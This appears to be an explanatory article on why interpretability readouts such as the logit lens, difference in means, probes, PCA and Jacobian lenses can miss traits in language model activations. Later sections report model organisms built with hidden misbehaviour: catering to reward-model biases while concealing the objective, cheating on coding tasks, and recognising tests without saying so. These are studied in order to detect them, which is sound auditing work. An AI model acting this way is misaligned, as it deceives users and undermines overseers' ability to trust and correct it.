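# Why logit lens, difference-in-means and PCA readouts can miss traits present in a language model's activations

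## What do these methods read, and what counts as missing a trait?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In doing so it produces a very large number of intermediate values, which interpretability researchers study to work out what the model represents. One use of this research is auditing models for behavioural traits, which are dispositions that show across many outputs, such as flattery, caution or a readiness to deceive. Researchers usually start with a few simple calculations: the logit lens, difference in means, linear probes and principal component analysis (PCA). Each is a readout, a procedure that turns the intermediate values into a claim about what the model represents. These readouts often work, but sometimes they return nothing, or a list of unrelated words, on models that plainly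 show the trait. Deciding whether the readout failed in such a case requires some definitions.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), gives the figures for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in the largest version, a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token of the input. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 in this case. A layer does not replace the vector; it computes an update and adds it on. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write one layer as two additions:

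$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$. Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately, and LN rescales the vector before each step. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own, and an activation is the vector at one layer and one position. A 20-token sentence in the largest GPT-2 yields 960 activations (20 positions times 48 layers), so researchers nearly always examine only a small part of them.

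After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector once more, a step known as the final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

Each row produces one token's score, or logit, through a dot product with the final activation, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Each token therefore has a direction in activation space, and the token becomes more likely when the final activation points that way. Most readouts extend this idea from tokens to concepts by looking for a direction that represents, for example, truth or flattery.

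### The readouts, applied to a model trained to flatter

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 model organisms in *AuditBench* to test detection methods. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. One of their 14 behaviours is flattery, in which the model praises the user in ways that suit the conversation. Praise is only part of what researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats it as an explicit form of sycophancy, separate from agreement with the user's opinions. In this example, "flattery" means praise alone. Suppose a researcher has the flattering model and the original model it was trained from, and wants to find the flattery in the activations.

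**Logit lens.** The lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The output is a ranked list of tokens. This can work because every layer adds to the same running vector, which, according to nostalgebraist, tends to keep the meaning of each coordinate the same from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the list often came close to the model's final guess long before the last layer. Researchers also apply the lens to a direction instead of an activation. For the flattering model, the lens would count as finding the trait if words like "wonderful", "praise" or "compliment" appeared near the top of the list on prompts where the original model's list has no such words. But just before the model writes "brilliant" in "What a brilliant question", the lens may well list "brilliant" as a guess at the next word,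 which is weak evidence of a general disposition. In the blog post, nostalgebraist already described the lens as partial and recorded nonsense at some early layers.

**Difference in means.** This readout needs labelled examples. The researcher collects replies with flattery and replies without it, records an activation for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

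For example, imagine a model whose activations have only two coordinates. If flattering replies average (10, 3) and plain ones average (10, 1), then $w$ = (0, 2), and the 10 that both groups share cancels. A new reply's score is the dot product of its activation with $w$, so (11, 2.8) scores 5.6 and (12, 1.2) scores 2.4. The method detects flattery if these scores rank new flattering replies above new plain ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *PoolBench* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly drawn positive example outscores a randomly drawn negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0.

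Vennemeyer and colleagues ran this test on sycophantic praise and report AUROCs above 0.9. In Qwen3-30B, an open model, praise was separable by layer 8. The researchers had inserted the praise into the replies, varying the wording and using look-alike phrases such as "perfectly adequate" as controls. These scores therefore establish that the activations register praise in the text, but not that the model is disposed to give it.

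**Linear probe.** A probe uses the same labelled examples but lets an optimiser choose the weights:

$$p(\text{flattery} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the predicted probabilities to the labels. The probe can put weight on any coordinate that improves the fit, whereas the two averages alone determine the difference in means. Success again means a high AUROC on replies outside the training set.

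A flexible probe can score well by memorising. To measure how much of the score comes from the probe itself, researchers can use a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels and compare the two results. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, call the difference in accuracy "selectivity". They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, and for the control they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

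*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this construction, arguing that the best model for such a control is a pure memoriser and that the task may look nothing like natural language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents the check with the same formula. Researchers now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, includes a control that shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because a probe might merely recognise the position. For flattery, a sensible control would give each question in the dataset a random label. If the probe could predict those labels from new replies to the same questions, it would be recognising the questions.

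**PCA.** Principal component analysis uses no labels. It subtracts the average activation and returns the direction along which the remainder varies most:

$$w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h)$$

A variant of PCA uses contrast pairs, ideally a flattering and a plain reply to the same question. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, scales each difference to length one, and runs PCA on the results. Either version finds flattery if a leading component has flattering replies at one end and plain replies at the other, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. In the invented two-coordinate model, if the subject of conversation moves the first coordinate between 5 and 15 while flattery moves the second only between 1 and 3, the leading component from plain PCA follows the subject.

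All four readouts measure activations without changing them. Steering is an intervention in which the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$, and observes whether the behaviour changes. If a positive $\alpha$ produces more flattery and a negative $\alpha$ less, and random vectors of the same length have neither effect, the direction has a causal effect on flattery.

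### Five claims, and what a miss is

A researcher who reports having "found flattery in the model" might mean any of five things.

1. **The model flatters.** The evidence for this lies in its outputs, and having trained the model to flatter does not settle it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) put 13 AuditBench models through a preregistered check. Each had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of trigger prompts, and to beat the untrained Qwen3-14B by a margin whose lower confidence bound exceeded 20 percentage points. Seven passed.
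2. **The recorded activations differ** between flattering and plain cases. If the outputs differ, something in the computation must differ too, but perhaps not at the layer and token that the researcher recorded.
3. **A linear probe can separate them.** This is a stronger claim, since two sets of activations can differ in ways that no weighted sum of coordinates picks up.
4. **The readout names the trait in words.** Of the basic readouts only the logit lens attempts this, and it has only single tokens to do it with. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) excluded 81 of 500 concepts from a measure of how readily a concept can be put into words, because no single token stood for them.
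5. **The model uses that direction to produce flattery.** Steering is the usual test.

Careful researchers first establish that the model shows the behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) compute directions for traits such as sycophancy as differences in means. Before doing so, they have a judge model score every reply from 0 to 100 and discard those that do not express the trait. They consider this filter necessary for a meaningful direction.

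In experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, several of the claims held for praise. The direction that separated it also raised the rate of praise when they steered with it. In other experiments, only some of the claims hold. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small model, Gemma 2-2B, about invented places and people. A probe distinguished invented from real with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet the tokens most aligned with the difference-in-means direction were unrelated in meaning, and adding the direction made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The question sets were small, mostly 20 to 55 per condition, but the example is enough to show that success on one claim does not guarantee success on the others.

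A readout misses a trait when it is empty or nonsensical even though evidence independent of it shows that an earlier claim on the list holds. The jumbled tokens in Gemma are a miss because the activations demonstrably carried the distinction, but it was not visible in the word list. An empty readout is a correct negative when there was nothing to find. Empty readouts may be correct for the six AuditBench models that failed the behavioural check, although a model can fall short of a 50% threshold and still have the trait to some degree.

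Some cases fall in between. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt had a casual framing and 5% when the framing was neutral. A readout that found no sycophancy in activations from the neutral prompts would be roughly right about those activations, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model isn't sycophantic.

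Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent various tools for investigating their models, and the logit lens brought little benefit on any type of model. Some of these results may be misses, but confirming that would require checking the lens's token lists. The agent reliably identified flattery through ordinary chat, so the lens had almost no room to help on that trait. The score also depended on whether the agent named the behaviour among ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues document several tools that surfaced relevant evidence the agent then failed to use.

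### Why researchers start with these methods

People use these methods in large part because they require few resources. The logit lens needs only a normalisation and a matrix already in the model. A difference in means needs two averages and has no parameters to train. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 training examples per concept, and each set of 144 cost less than a US cent to generate.

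The other part is that the methods work. AxBench tests whether a method can tell passages that contain a concept from passages that do not, using 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma models. Average AUROCs for some of the methods were:

| Method | Uses labels? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | yes | 0.917 |
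| Word counts, no access to the model | yes | 0.914 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | no | 0.712 |
| Sparse autoencoder | no | 0.695 |
| PCA | no | 0.652 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features, and it takes far more compute to train than any of the simple methods. Later work has not overturned the result on detection. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports 0.937 for a new dictionary method at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where difference in means had scored 0.946. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a difference in means built from only 25 sentences beat both a sparse autoencoder and a model trained to answer questions about activations, though the test covered just ten concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's poor assessment of sparse autoencoders, but its challenge concerns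 steering rather than detection.

It is less clear how far this success extends to behavioural traits. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on AxBench, so most of the concepts must leave obvious traces in vocabulary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept list leans towards individual tokens and misses higher-level abstractions. A disposition to flatter or deceive may not leave such traces. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) offers some evidence on this. A supervised linear classifier beat difference in means by a median of only 0.008 AUROC over all its test cases, but the gap was 0.117 on the 22 hard cases. The failures of difference in means clustered in a handful of concepts, including deception.

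## Why does the logit lens often give unrelated words?

In the Gemma experiment, a probe separated invented places and people from real ones perfectly, yet the tokens closest to the corresponding direction were unrelated to the topic. A linear probe can use information along any direction in the activation, whereas the logit lens can only use information along the directions that the unembedding matrix assigns to tokens. A trait might not lie along those directions for two reasons. The model may store it in other coordinates at that layer and convert it later, in which case a lens that corrects the coordinates can recover it. Or the trait may sit in a part of the activation that the model uses but isn't ready to put into words, and then correcting the coordinates doesn't help.

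### Layers use different coordinates

The unembedding acts only on the last activation, so only the last layers have to line up with it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the residual stream has no built-in basis, and that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation. The logit lens is therefore accurate only at layers where the concept already lies along the direction it has in the final layer.

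Because layers only add to the vector, this is often roughly true. If $u_k$ is the update from layer $k$, the final activation is the activation at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers write:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} u_k$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum of the updates that later layers add to $h_\ell$. The error is small near the end of the model, where few updates remain. At earlier layers many updates remain, and because they depend on $h_\ell$, they can move information from one direction to another.

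In a toy model with two coordinates and two tokens, the unembedding row for "praise" is (1, 0) and the row for "river" is (0, 1). Halfway through, the model stores praise along the second coordinate, and the later layers swap the two coordinates. A midway activation of (1, 4) therefore contains a lot of praise. The logit lens gives "praise" a score of 1 and "river" a score of 4, so the researcher reads "river". Swapping the coordinates first gives (4, 1), and "praise" gets the higher score.

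*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* summarises earlier work that found this kind of drift in real models, where the statistics of activations differ more when more layers separate them. The same work found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT, two open models from 2022.

### Two ways to estimate the missing map

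The natural repair is to estimate the map from each layer to the last one. Belrose and colleagues did this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which has a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts both until the token probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, take a different route in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what an activation causes later in the model. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small vector $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and through attention it also reaches later positions. To first order,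 its effect on the final activation at position $t'$ is

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \, \delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, because the model is nonlinear. A single Jacobian therefore mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use of the concept in that one text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions, over all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

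$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

(Their default version actually stops at the second-last layer, since including the last one sometimes added noise.)

Setting $J_\ell = I$, the identity matrix, gives back the logit lens. The sum of updates above shows what that choice throws away. At the same position, $t' = t$, differentiating the sum gives

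$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell} \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} u_k$$

and the logit lens keeps only the first term. In the two-coordinate model, the full matrix is the one that swaps the coordinates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = I + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lenses give visibly different readouts. One test prompt requires the model to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". Depth is the percentage of the way through the layers.

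| Lens | Map to the last layer | Source of the map | Readout on the Mars prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | none needed | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% depth; "Mars" and "red" above |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | training to match the final output | "red" from 38% depth onward |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | average derivative | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

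Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens ranked the intermediates highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four, and it was already ahead when they averaged over only ten prompts. It also did better in interventions on multi-step prompts, where removing its direction for the intermediate disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

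The tuned lens came last in this test. Gurnee and colleagues think it is too good at its training task, since it predicts what kind of token the answer will be and skips the steps in between. They found that in early layers its matrix is effectively the identity and its advantage over the logit lens comes from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A plausible word from an early layer may therefore contain no information about the activation. A lens that predicts the output is also less useful for finding traits, because it tends to return words that the researcher could have read in the reply.

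The J-lens can also be applied to directions. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by the inner product between their vectors and a direction, and separately approximates the direction as a sum of a few token vectors. A researcher could do the same with a difference-in-means direction for flattery.

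In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens also gives noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether an averaged derivative is a poor approximation over that many layers.

### Most of an activation is not ready for words

Even where the J-lens works, it misses most of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues split activations into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. They allow only a small number of vectors, usually 25 or fewer, with no negative weights. Without a limit, the J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation, because there are more tokens than coordinates, and the split would be meaningless. The closest match within these limits is the verbalizable part, which the model is in a position to put into words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in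 activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

The share was even smaller for individual concepts. The researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, which is close to taking a difference in means. The verbalizable part, built from up to 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance. Variance is proportional to squared length, so a concept vector of length 10 would have a verbalizable part about 2.5 long and a remainder about 9.7 long.

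They then tested which part determines what the model says. The prompt told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before the model answered, the researchers swapped its choice for another item in the activations, say rugby for soccer, and checked whether the new item reached the model's top five candidate answers. They scaled all the changes to the same size.

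- Exchanging pure J-lens vectors worked in 88% of trials.
- Exchanging the verbalizable parts of the two concept vectors worked in 59%.
- Exchanging the remainders worked in 5%, and in none once the researchers stopped later layers from copying the concept back into verbalizable form.

By this measure, a direction can represent a concept well even if most of it has almost no effect on whether the model names that concept. However, the test favors the J-lens vectors because they are derived from effects on the output, and Gurnee and colleagues say they expected some relationship by construction. Part of the remainder could also reflect other features of the prompt that the subtraction failed to remove, rather than the concept itself.

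A separate experiment addresses the second reservation by showing that the model can use a property that doesn't appear in the lens. The model read a short passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it answered with the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens at any point in the passage. When asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, but the word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues show four more examples, covering dialect, register, grammatical number and tone.

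These are single passages, but a larger test with 24 texts per category supports the same conclusion. The researchers built a difference-in-means probe for each property and removed its verbalizable part. Past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. An instruction to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the lens but barely moved the probe. So a difference in means can detect a property that a corrected lens misses, and the lens can show a word for a property the text doesn't have.

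Flattery could resemble tense in this respect, because a model that routinely praises every user could do so without representing the word "flattery". This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments tested flattery. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar extrapolation about misaligned behaviour, which they think the J-lens could miss if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic.

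### Traits that have no token

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can only show single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to recognise that the two belong together. "Blackmail" shows up as "black". *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses both lenses to study AI agents that give in to a majority, works around this by looking for the first token of each content word in a concept's name, which is possible when the researcher knows the name in advance.

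Behavioural traits are harder to read with the logit lens than names are. "Defers to the user" is a phrase, and its individual words appear in many unrelated contexts. A model could represent the trait as one clear direction that overlaps slightly with many tokens, such as "agree", "yes", "sorry" and "correct", without overlapping strongly with any token.

Rough arithmetic shows why such a direction produces unrelated words instead of the right words with lower scores. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, the size of the largest GPT-2, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1600} = 0.025$. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the best chance match among that many random directions would be about 0.1. Suppose the deference direction has a similarity of 0.05 with each of 50 relevant words. Those words all score above average, but enough irrelevant tokens will score higher by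 chance to fill the top of the list.

The signal is still detectable in the average similarity over the 50 words, which is 0.05. For 50 random tokens, that average would typically differ from zero by only about $0.025/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.0035$. Real token vectors are not random, and the vectors of related words overlap, so the true margin would be smaller. Still, the example is a reason to score a list of words chosen in advance, along with a matched list of control words, before concluding that a lens readout contains no signal.

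Gurnee and colleagues also built a template lens to read out words longer than one token. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the activations just before the model would output that word, subtracted the overall mean, and corrected for how activations usually vary. On 126 multi-step prompts, the template lens recovered intermediate words of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones, while the J-lens got sharply worse as the words grew longer. On the blackmail prompt, the template lens returned "blackmail". However, it shares some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer, and someone still has to choose its vocabulary.

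The oracle lens, a version that needs more compute, trains two further models to propose whole phrases. Its phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in activations from Claude Haiku 4.5, after rescaling to even out the directions. Because of the rescaling, this can't be compared directly with the 10% figure. But it does suggest that what counts as verbalizable depends partly on the dictionary, and that phrases would describe some of what single tokens can't.

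### What the lenses have found

Despite these problems, Gurnee and colleagues describe the logit lens as quite useful in practice. They say it captures much of what the J-lens captures, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

The J-lens also revealed signs of trained-in misbehaviour in two model organisms. One had come to believe during training that reward models, which score a model's replies, have certain biases, and it had learned to cater to those biases while hiding this objective from the user. Gurnee and colleagues read the activations at the start of its replies, including replies to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The tokens "reward" and "bias" appeared consistently among the top 25, and neither appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The plain logit lens returned neither word for the same model at the same positions.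 Since the two lenses differ only in the matrix $J_\ell$, this is direct evidence that reading activations in the wrong coordinates can hide a trait.

The other organism had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers forced its replies to 40 ordinary coding prompts to start with "I", the lens often showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while a clean baseline showed almost none. No version of the model showed this signal on prompts that didn't involve code, which fits misbehaviour confined to coding. However, the words already appeared after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat, before any reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The lens may therefore have been picking up the subject of those documents as much as a disposition to cheat.

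In both cases the researchers knew what to look for. Most of the top tokens in the hidden-objective model were ordinary ones like "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and an auditor with no hypothesis could easily have missed "reward". Both behaviours also have convenient one-word names. A test by Gurnee and colleagues gives some idea of how the lens performs when its user is less prepared. They gave an automated auditor J-lens readouts for six transcripts and asked it to judge 18 claims about the model's internal states. On four transcripts it did about as well as an auditor with a natural-language autoencoder, a trained tool that describes activations in sentences. It did worse on the other two. In one of those, the claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before any obvious cue, and the J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens at those positions. The correct answers came from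 the autoencoder, so it's not clear which tool was wrong.

### Tests by other researchers

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic's own closed models, so replications on open models matter a lot. Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, did the replication. It is good evidence that the method isn't peculiar to Claude, but it doesn't cover every result. A single worked example, like the one in the blog post *J-Space*, shows little more than that the method runs on an open model.

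A negative result from the J-lens needs at least as much scrutiny as a positive one. Poor next-token prediction doesn't contradict the results of Gurnee and colleagues, because the lens is supposed to reveal intermediate content, not the output. The J-lens will usually predict the next token less well than other lenses. Gurnee and colleagues report that on their own models it did worse than even the logit lens through most of the layers, and they regard this as a strength. A failure on a very small model is also weak evidence against their results, since they studied mainly large models and say they don't know whether small ones have the same structure.

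The readout also depends on which model the lens was fitted on. *Silent Dissent* applied both lenses to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The ready-made J-lens for Gemma had been fitted on the base model, so *Silent Dissent* refitted it on the instruction-tuned version under study and checked its code against the original implementation. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) instead fits one J-lens per ancestor model and combines it with each organism's own unembedding. This is reasonable if the additional training barely changed the map between layers, but an empty readout could also mean that the training changed the map substantially.

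The word list also needs to be chosen carefully. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests the J-lens on a model organism built to study cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The researchers add up the probabilities the lens gives to a list of relevant words and measure how well the total predicts the model's behaviour. They use the word list from Gurnee and colleagues as well as minimal and extended lists, which makes it possible to tell whether a poor result comes from the lens or the word list. They took the range of layers from the original paper, so they could not have chosen layers to suit the result.

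Gurnee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.853 for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, using only the words "fictional" and "simulation" against 100 control words. But their labels came from the natural-language autoencoder, so the AUROC measures agreement between two readouts. Predicting behaviour is a harder test and more relevant to auditing.

Some empty readouts are ambiguous. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to go along with false statements in its prompt and used the J-lens to check whether it still represented them as false. Words related to falsity gave no sign that it did. The model may have accepted the statements, or its disbelief may have been in the non-verbalizable part, like the tense of a sentence. It is also possible that the lens, which the researchers had fitted on the original model, no longer matched the trained one.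 Telling these explanations apart would require a case where the model is known to disbelieve a statement and the same words do appear.

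## Do reading a trait and steering it use the same direction?

When a readout returns nothing, steering seems to offer a way to check it. If adding a direction to the activations makes the model flatter its users, the direction apparently has something to do with flattery, whatever its word list looks like. But reading and steering measure different things. For a direction $w$, a readout scores the activation as it stands, while the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the change:

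$$\text{reading: } w \cdot h_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } \Delta\,\text{logits} \approx \alpha J w$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. A direction reads well if activations with and without the trait differ along it, even if no later layer uses the difference. It steers well if later layers turn it into the behaviour, even if the model's own activations rarely vary along it. That allows four combinations, and there are reported examples of each:

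| | Steering produces the behaviour | Steering does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Readout succeeds** | Sycophantic praise; JSON formatting in Gemma 2-2B | Invented places in Gemma 2-2B; errors carried through a chain of reasoning in Gemma-2-9B |
| **Readout fails** | Country capitals in Llama-3.1-8B | Capitalising words in Mistral-7B |

The top right cell uses a trained probe or a difference in means as its readout, while the bottom row uses the logit lens, so the two mixed cells don't contradict each other.

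### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared reading and steering on 12 word tasks, such as giving a country's capital, an antonym or a plural. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =" for the capitals task.

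The steering direction was a difference in means known as a function vector. Nadaf averaged the last-token activation over 15 prompts with five worked examples each, then subtracted the average over the same 15 questions without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a question without examples should make the model do the task as if it had seen the examples. Nadaf tried a range of layers and strengths and kept the best accuracy.

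For the readout, Nadaf applied the logit lens to bare questions, without steering, and measured how often the first token of the correct answer was among the top ten tokens. The score again came from the best layer. Either method counted as successful on a task if it scored above 0.10.

Nadaf predicted that the lens would reveal answers where steering failed. That happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In another 10, steering worked and the lens failed. For country capitals on the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens did not exceed 0.056 at any layer.

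Nadaf also applied the lens to the function vectors themselves. Those for past tense, plurals and Spanish translation steered with over 0.90 accuracy, yet their top tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Depending on the model, an average of only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens matched any correct answer to the task, so someone judging the vectors by these tokens would have rejected vectors that worked.

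### Why an instruction need not resemble its answers

A direction that makes the model name a country's capital must produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. It therefore can't simply be the direction for either word, and it doesn't have to encode the name of any capital.

In a toy model with two coordinates, the first, $c$, is +1 for France and −1 for Japan, and the second, $g$, is a switch for naming capitals. Later layers multiply the two, so the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Tokyo" is $c \cdot g$. On a bare question $g = 0$ and neither city is ahead. Adding $v = (0, 1)$ puts the correct capital ahead by 1 for both countries. But the logit lens skips the multiplication and ranks tokens by the second coordinate of their unembedding rows, which may have nothing to do with cities. The Jacobian lens wouldn't show the cities either, because the derivative of $c \cdot g$ with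 respect to $g$ is $c$, which averages to zero over the two countries.

Some of Nadaf's other results fit this account. On the base Llama model, the capital vectors scored 0.665 on average with the template they came from and 0.632 with the other seven, so they didn't depend on one wording. They also worked best in early layers. When the lens could decode an answer, the answer typically appeared about 12 layers after the best layer for steering, which leaves layers in between where the model could carry out an operation.

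A direction that makes a model flatter people could work similarly, by changing how later layers respond to whatever the user has written, so it wouldn't have to resemble "brilliant" or "wonderful". But the word lists may hold some information that Nadaf's matching rule missed, because the rule counted only answers. A list containing "capital" but no answers would have scored zero. On the base Llama model, for example, the vector for naming a word's first letter gave mostly single characters, though not the correct ones.

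### Stronger decoders

The lens might have failed on the 10 cases because the answers were in the wrong coordinates. To test this, Nadaf trained a version of the tuned lens. It closed 1 of 14 gaps, raising the score for first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama from 0.047 to 0.128.

The count of 14 doesn't match the earlier 10. The extra four are probably the task of rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment, tested on four models. For the main count, Nadaf scored the lens on that task by whether it got the polarity right, but the second count appears to use the first token of the answer instead. Without those four, the tuned lens closes 1 of 10.

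Nadaf then trained a probe with a hidden layer to predict the answer from the activation, and tested it on words not seen in training. A second probe, trained on shuffled labels, served as a control. To count as a success, the real probe had to beat the control by at least 0.05. The real probe closed 5 of the 10 gaps, including the one the tuned lens had closed. In the clearest case, first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe scored 0.912, the control 0.346 and the logit lens 0.081.

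The control also exposed six false positives, all on the task of naming an object's colour. The real probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on every model, but the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Nadaf concludes that there remain five cases that none of the decoders tried could detect.

### How much of this holds up

The decoders were weaker than the ladder suggests. Nadaf's tuned lens was diagonal, meaning that it could only rescale each coordinate and add an offset:

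$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell$$

The decoder can't move information from one coordinate to another. In the earlier example where the later layers swap "praise" and "river", no rescaling undoes the swap. This restriction makes a failure less informative, since a weaker decoder can fail for more reasons. Nadaf describes the restriction as conservative and argues that it makes a failure more informative.

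For a held-out noun, the correct plural is usually a token that the probe never had to produce in training. On plurals in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the logit lens found 90% of the answers and the probe found none. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence on tasks where every word has its own answer, such as synonyms, which account for one of the five "invisible" cases. Three more are object colours. The dataset has only about eight colours and the probe is allowed ten guesses, so the real probe and the control both score near the maximum, and comparing them shows little. The fifth case is first letters on the base Llama, where the probe scored 0.331 and the control 0.309.

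The five successes are better evidence, because they show the activations held information the logit lens missed. Nadaf takes this as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the ladder goes from a diagonal lens to a network with a hidden layer, skipping an ordinary linear probe that might have done just as well.

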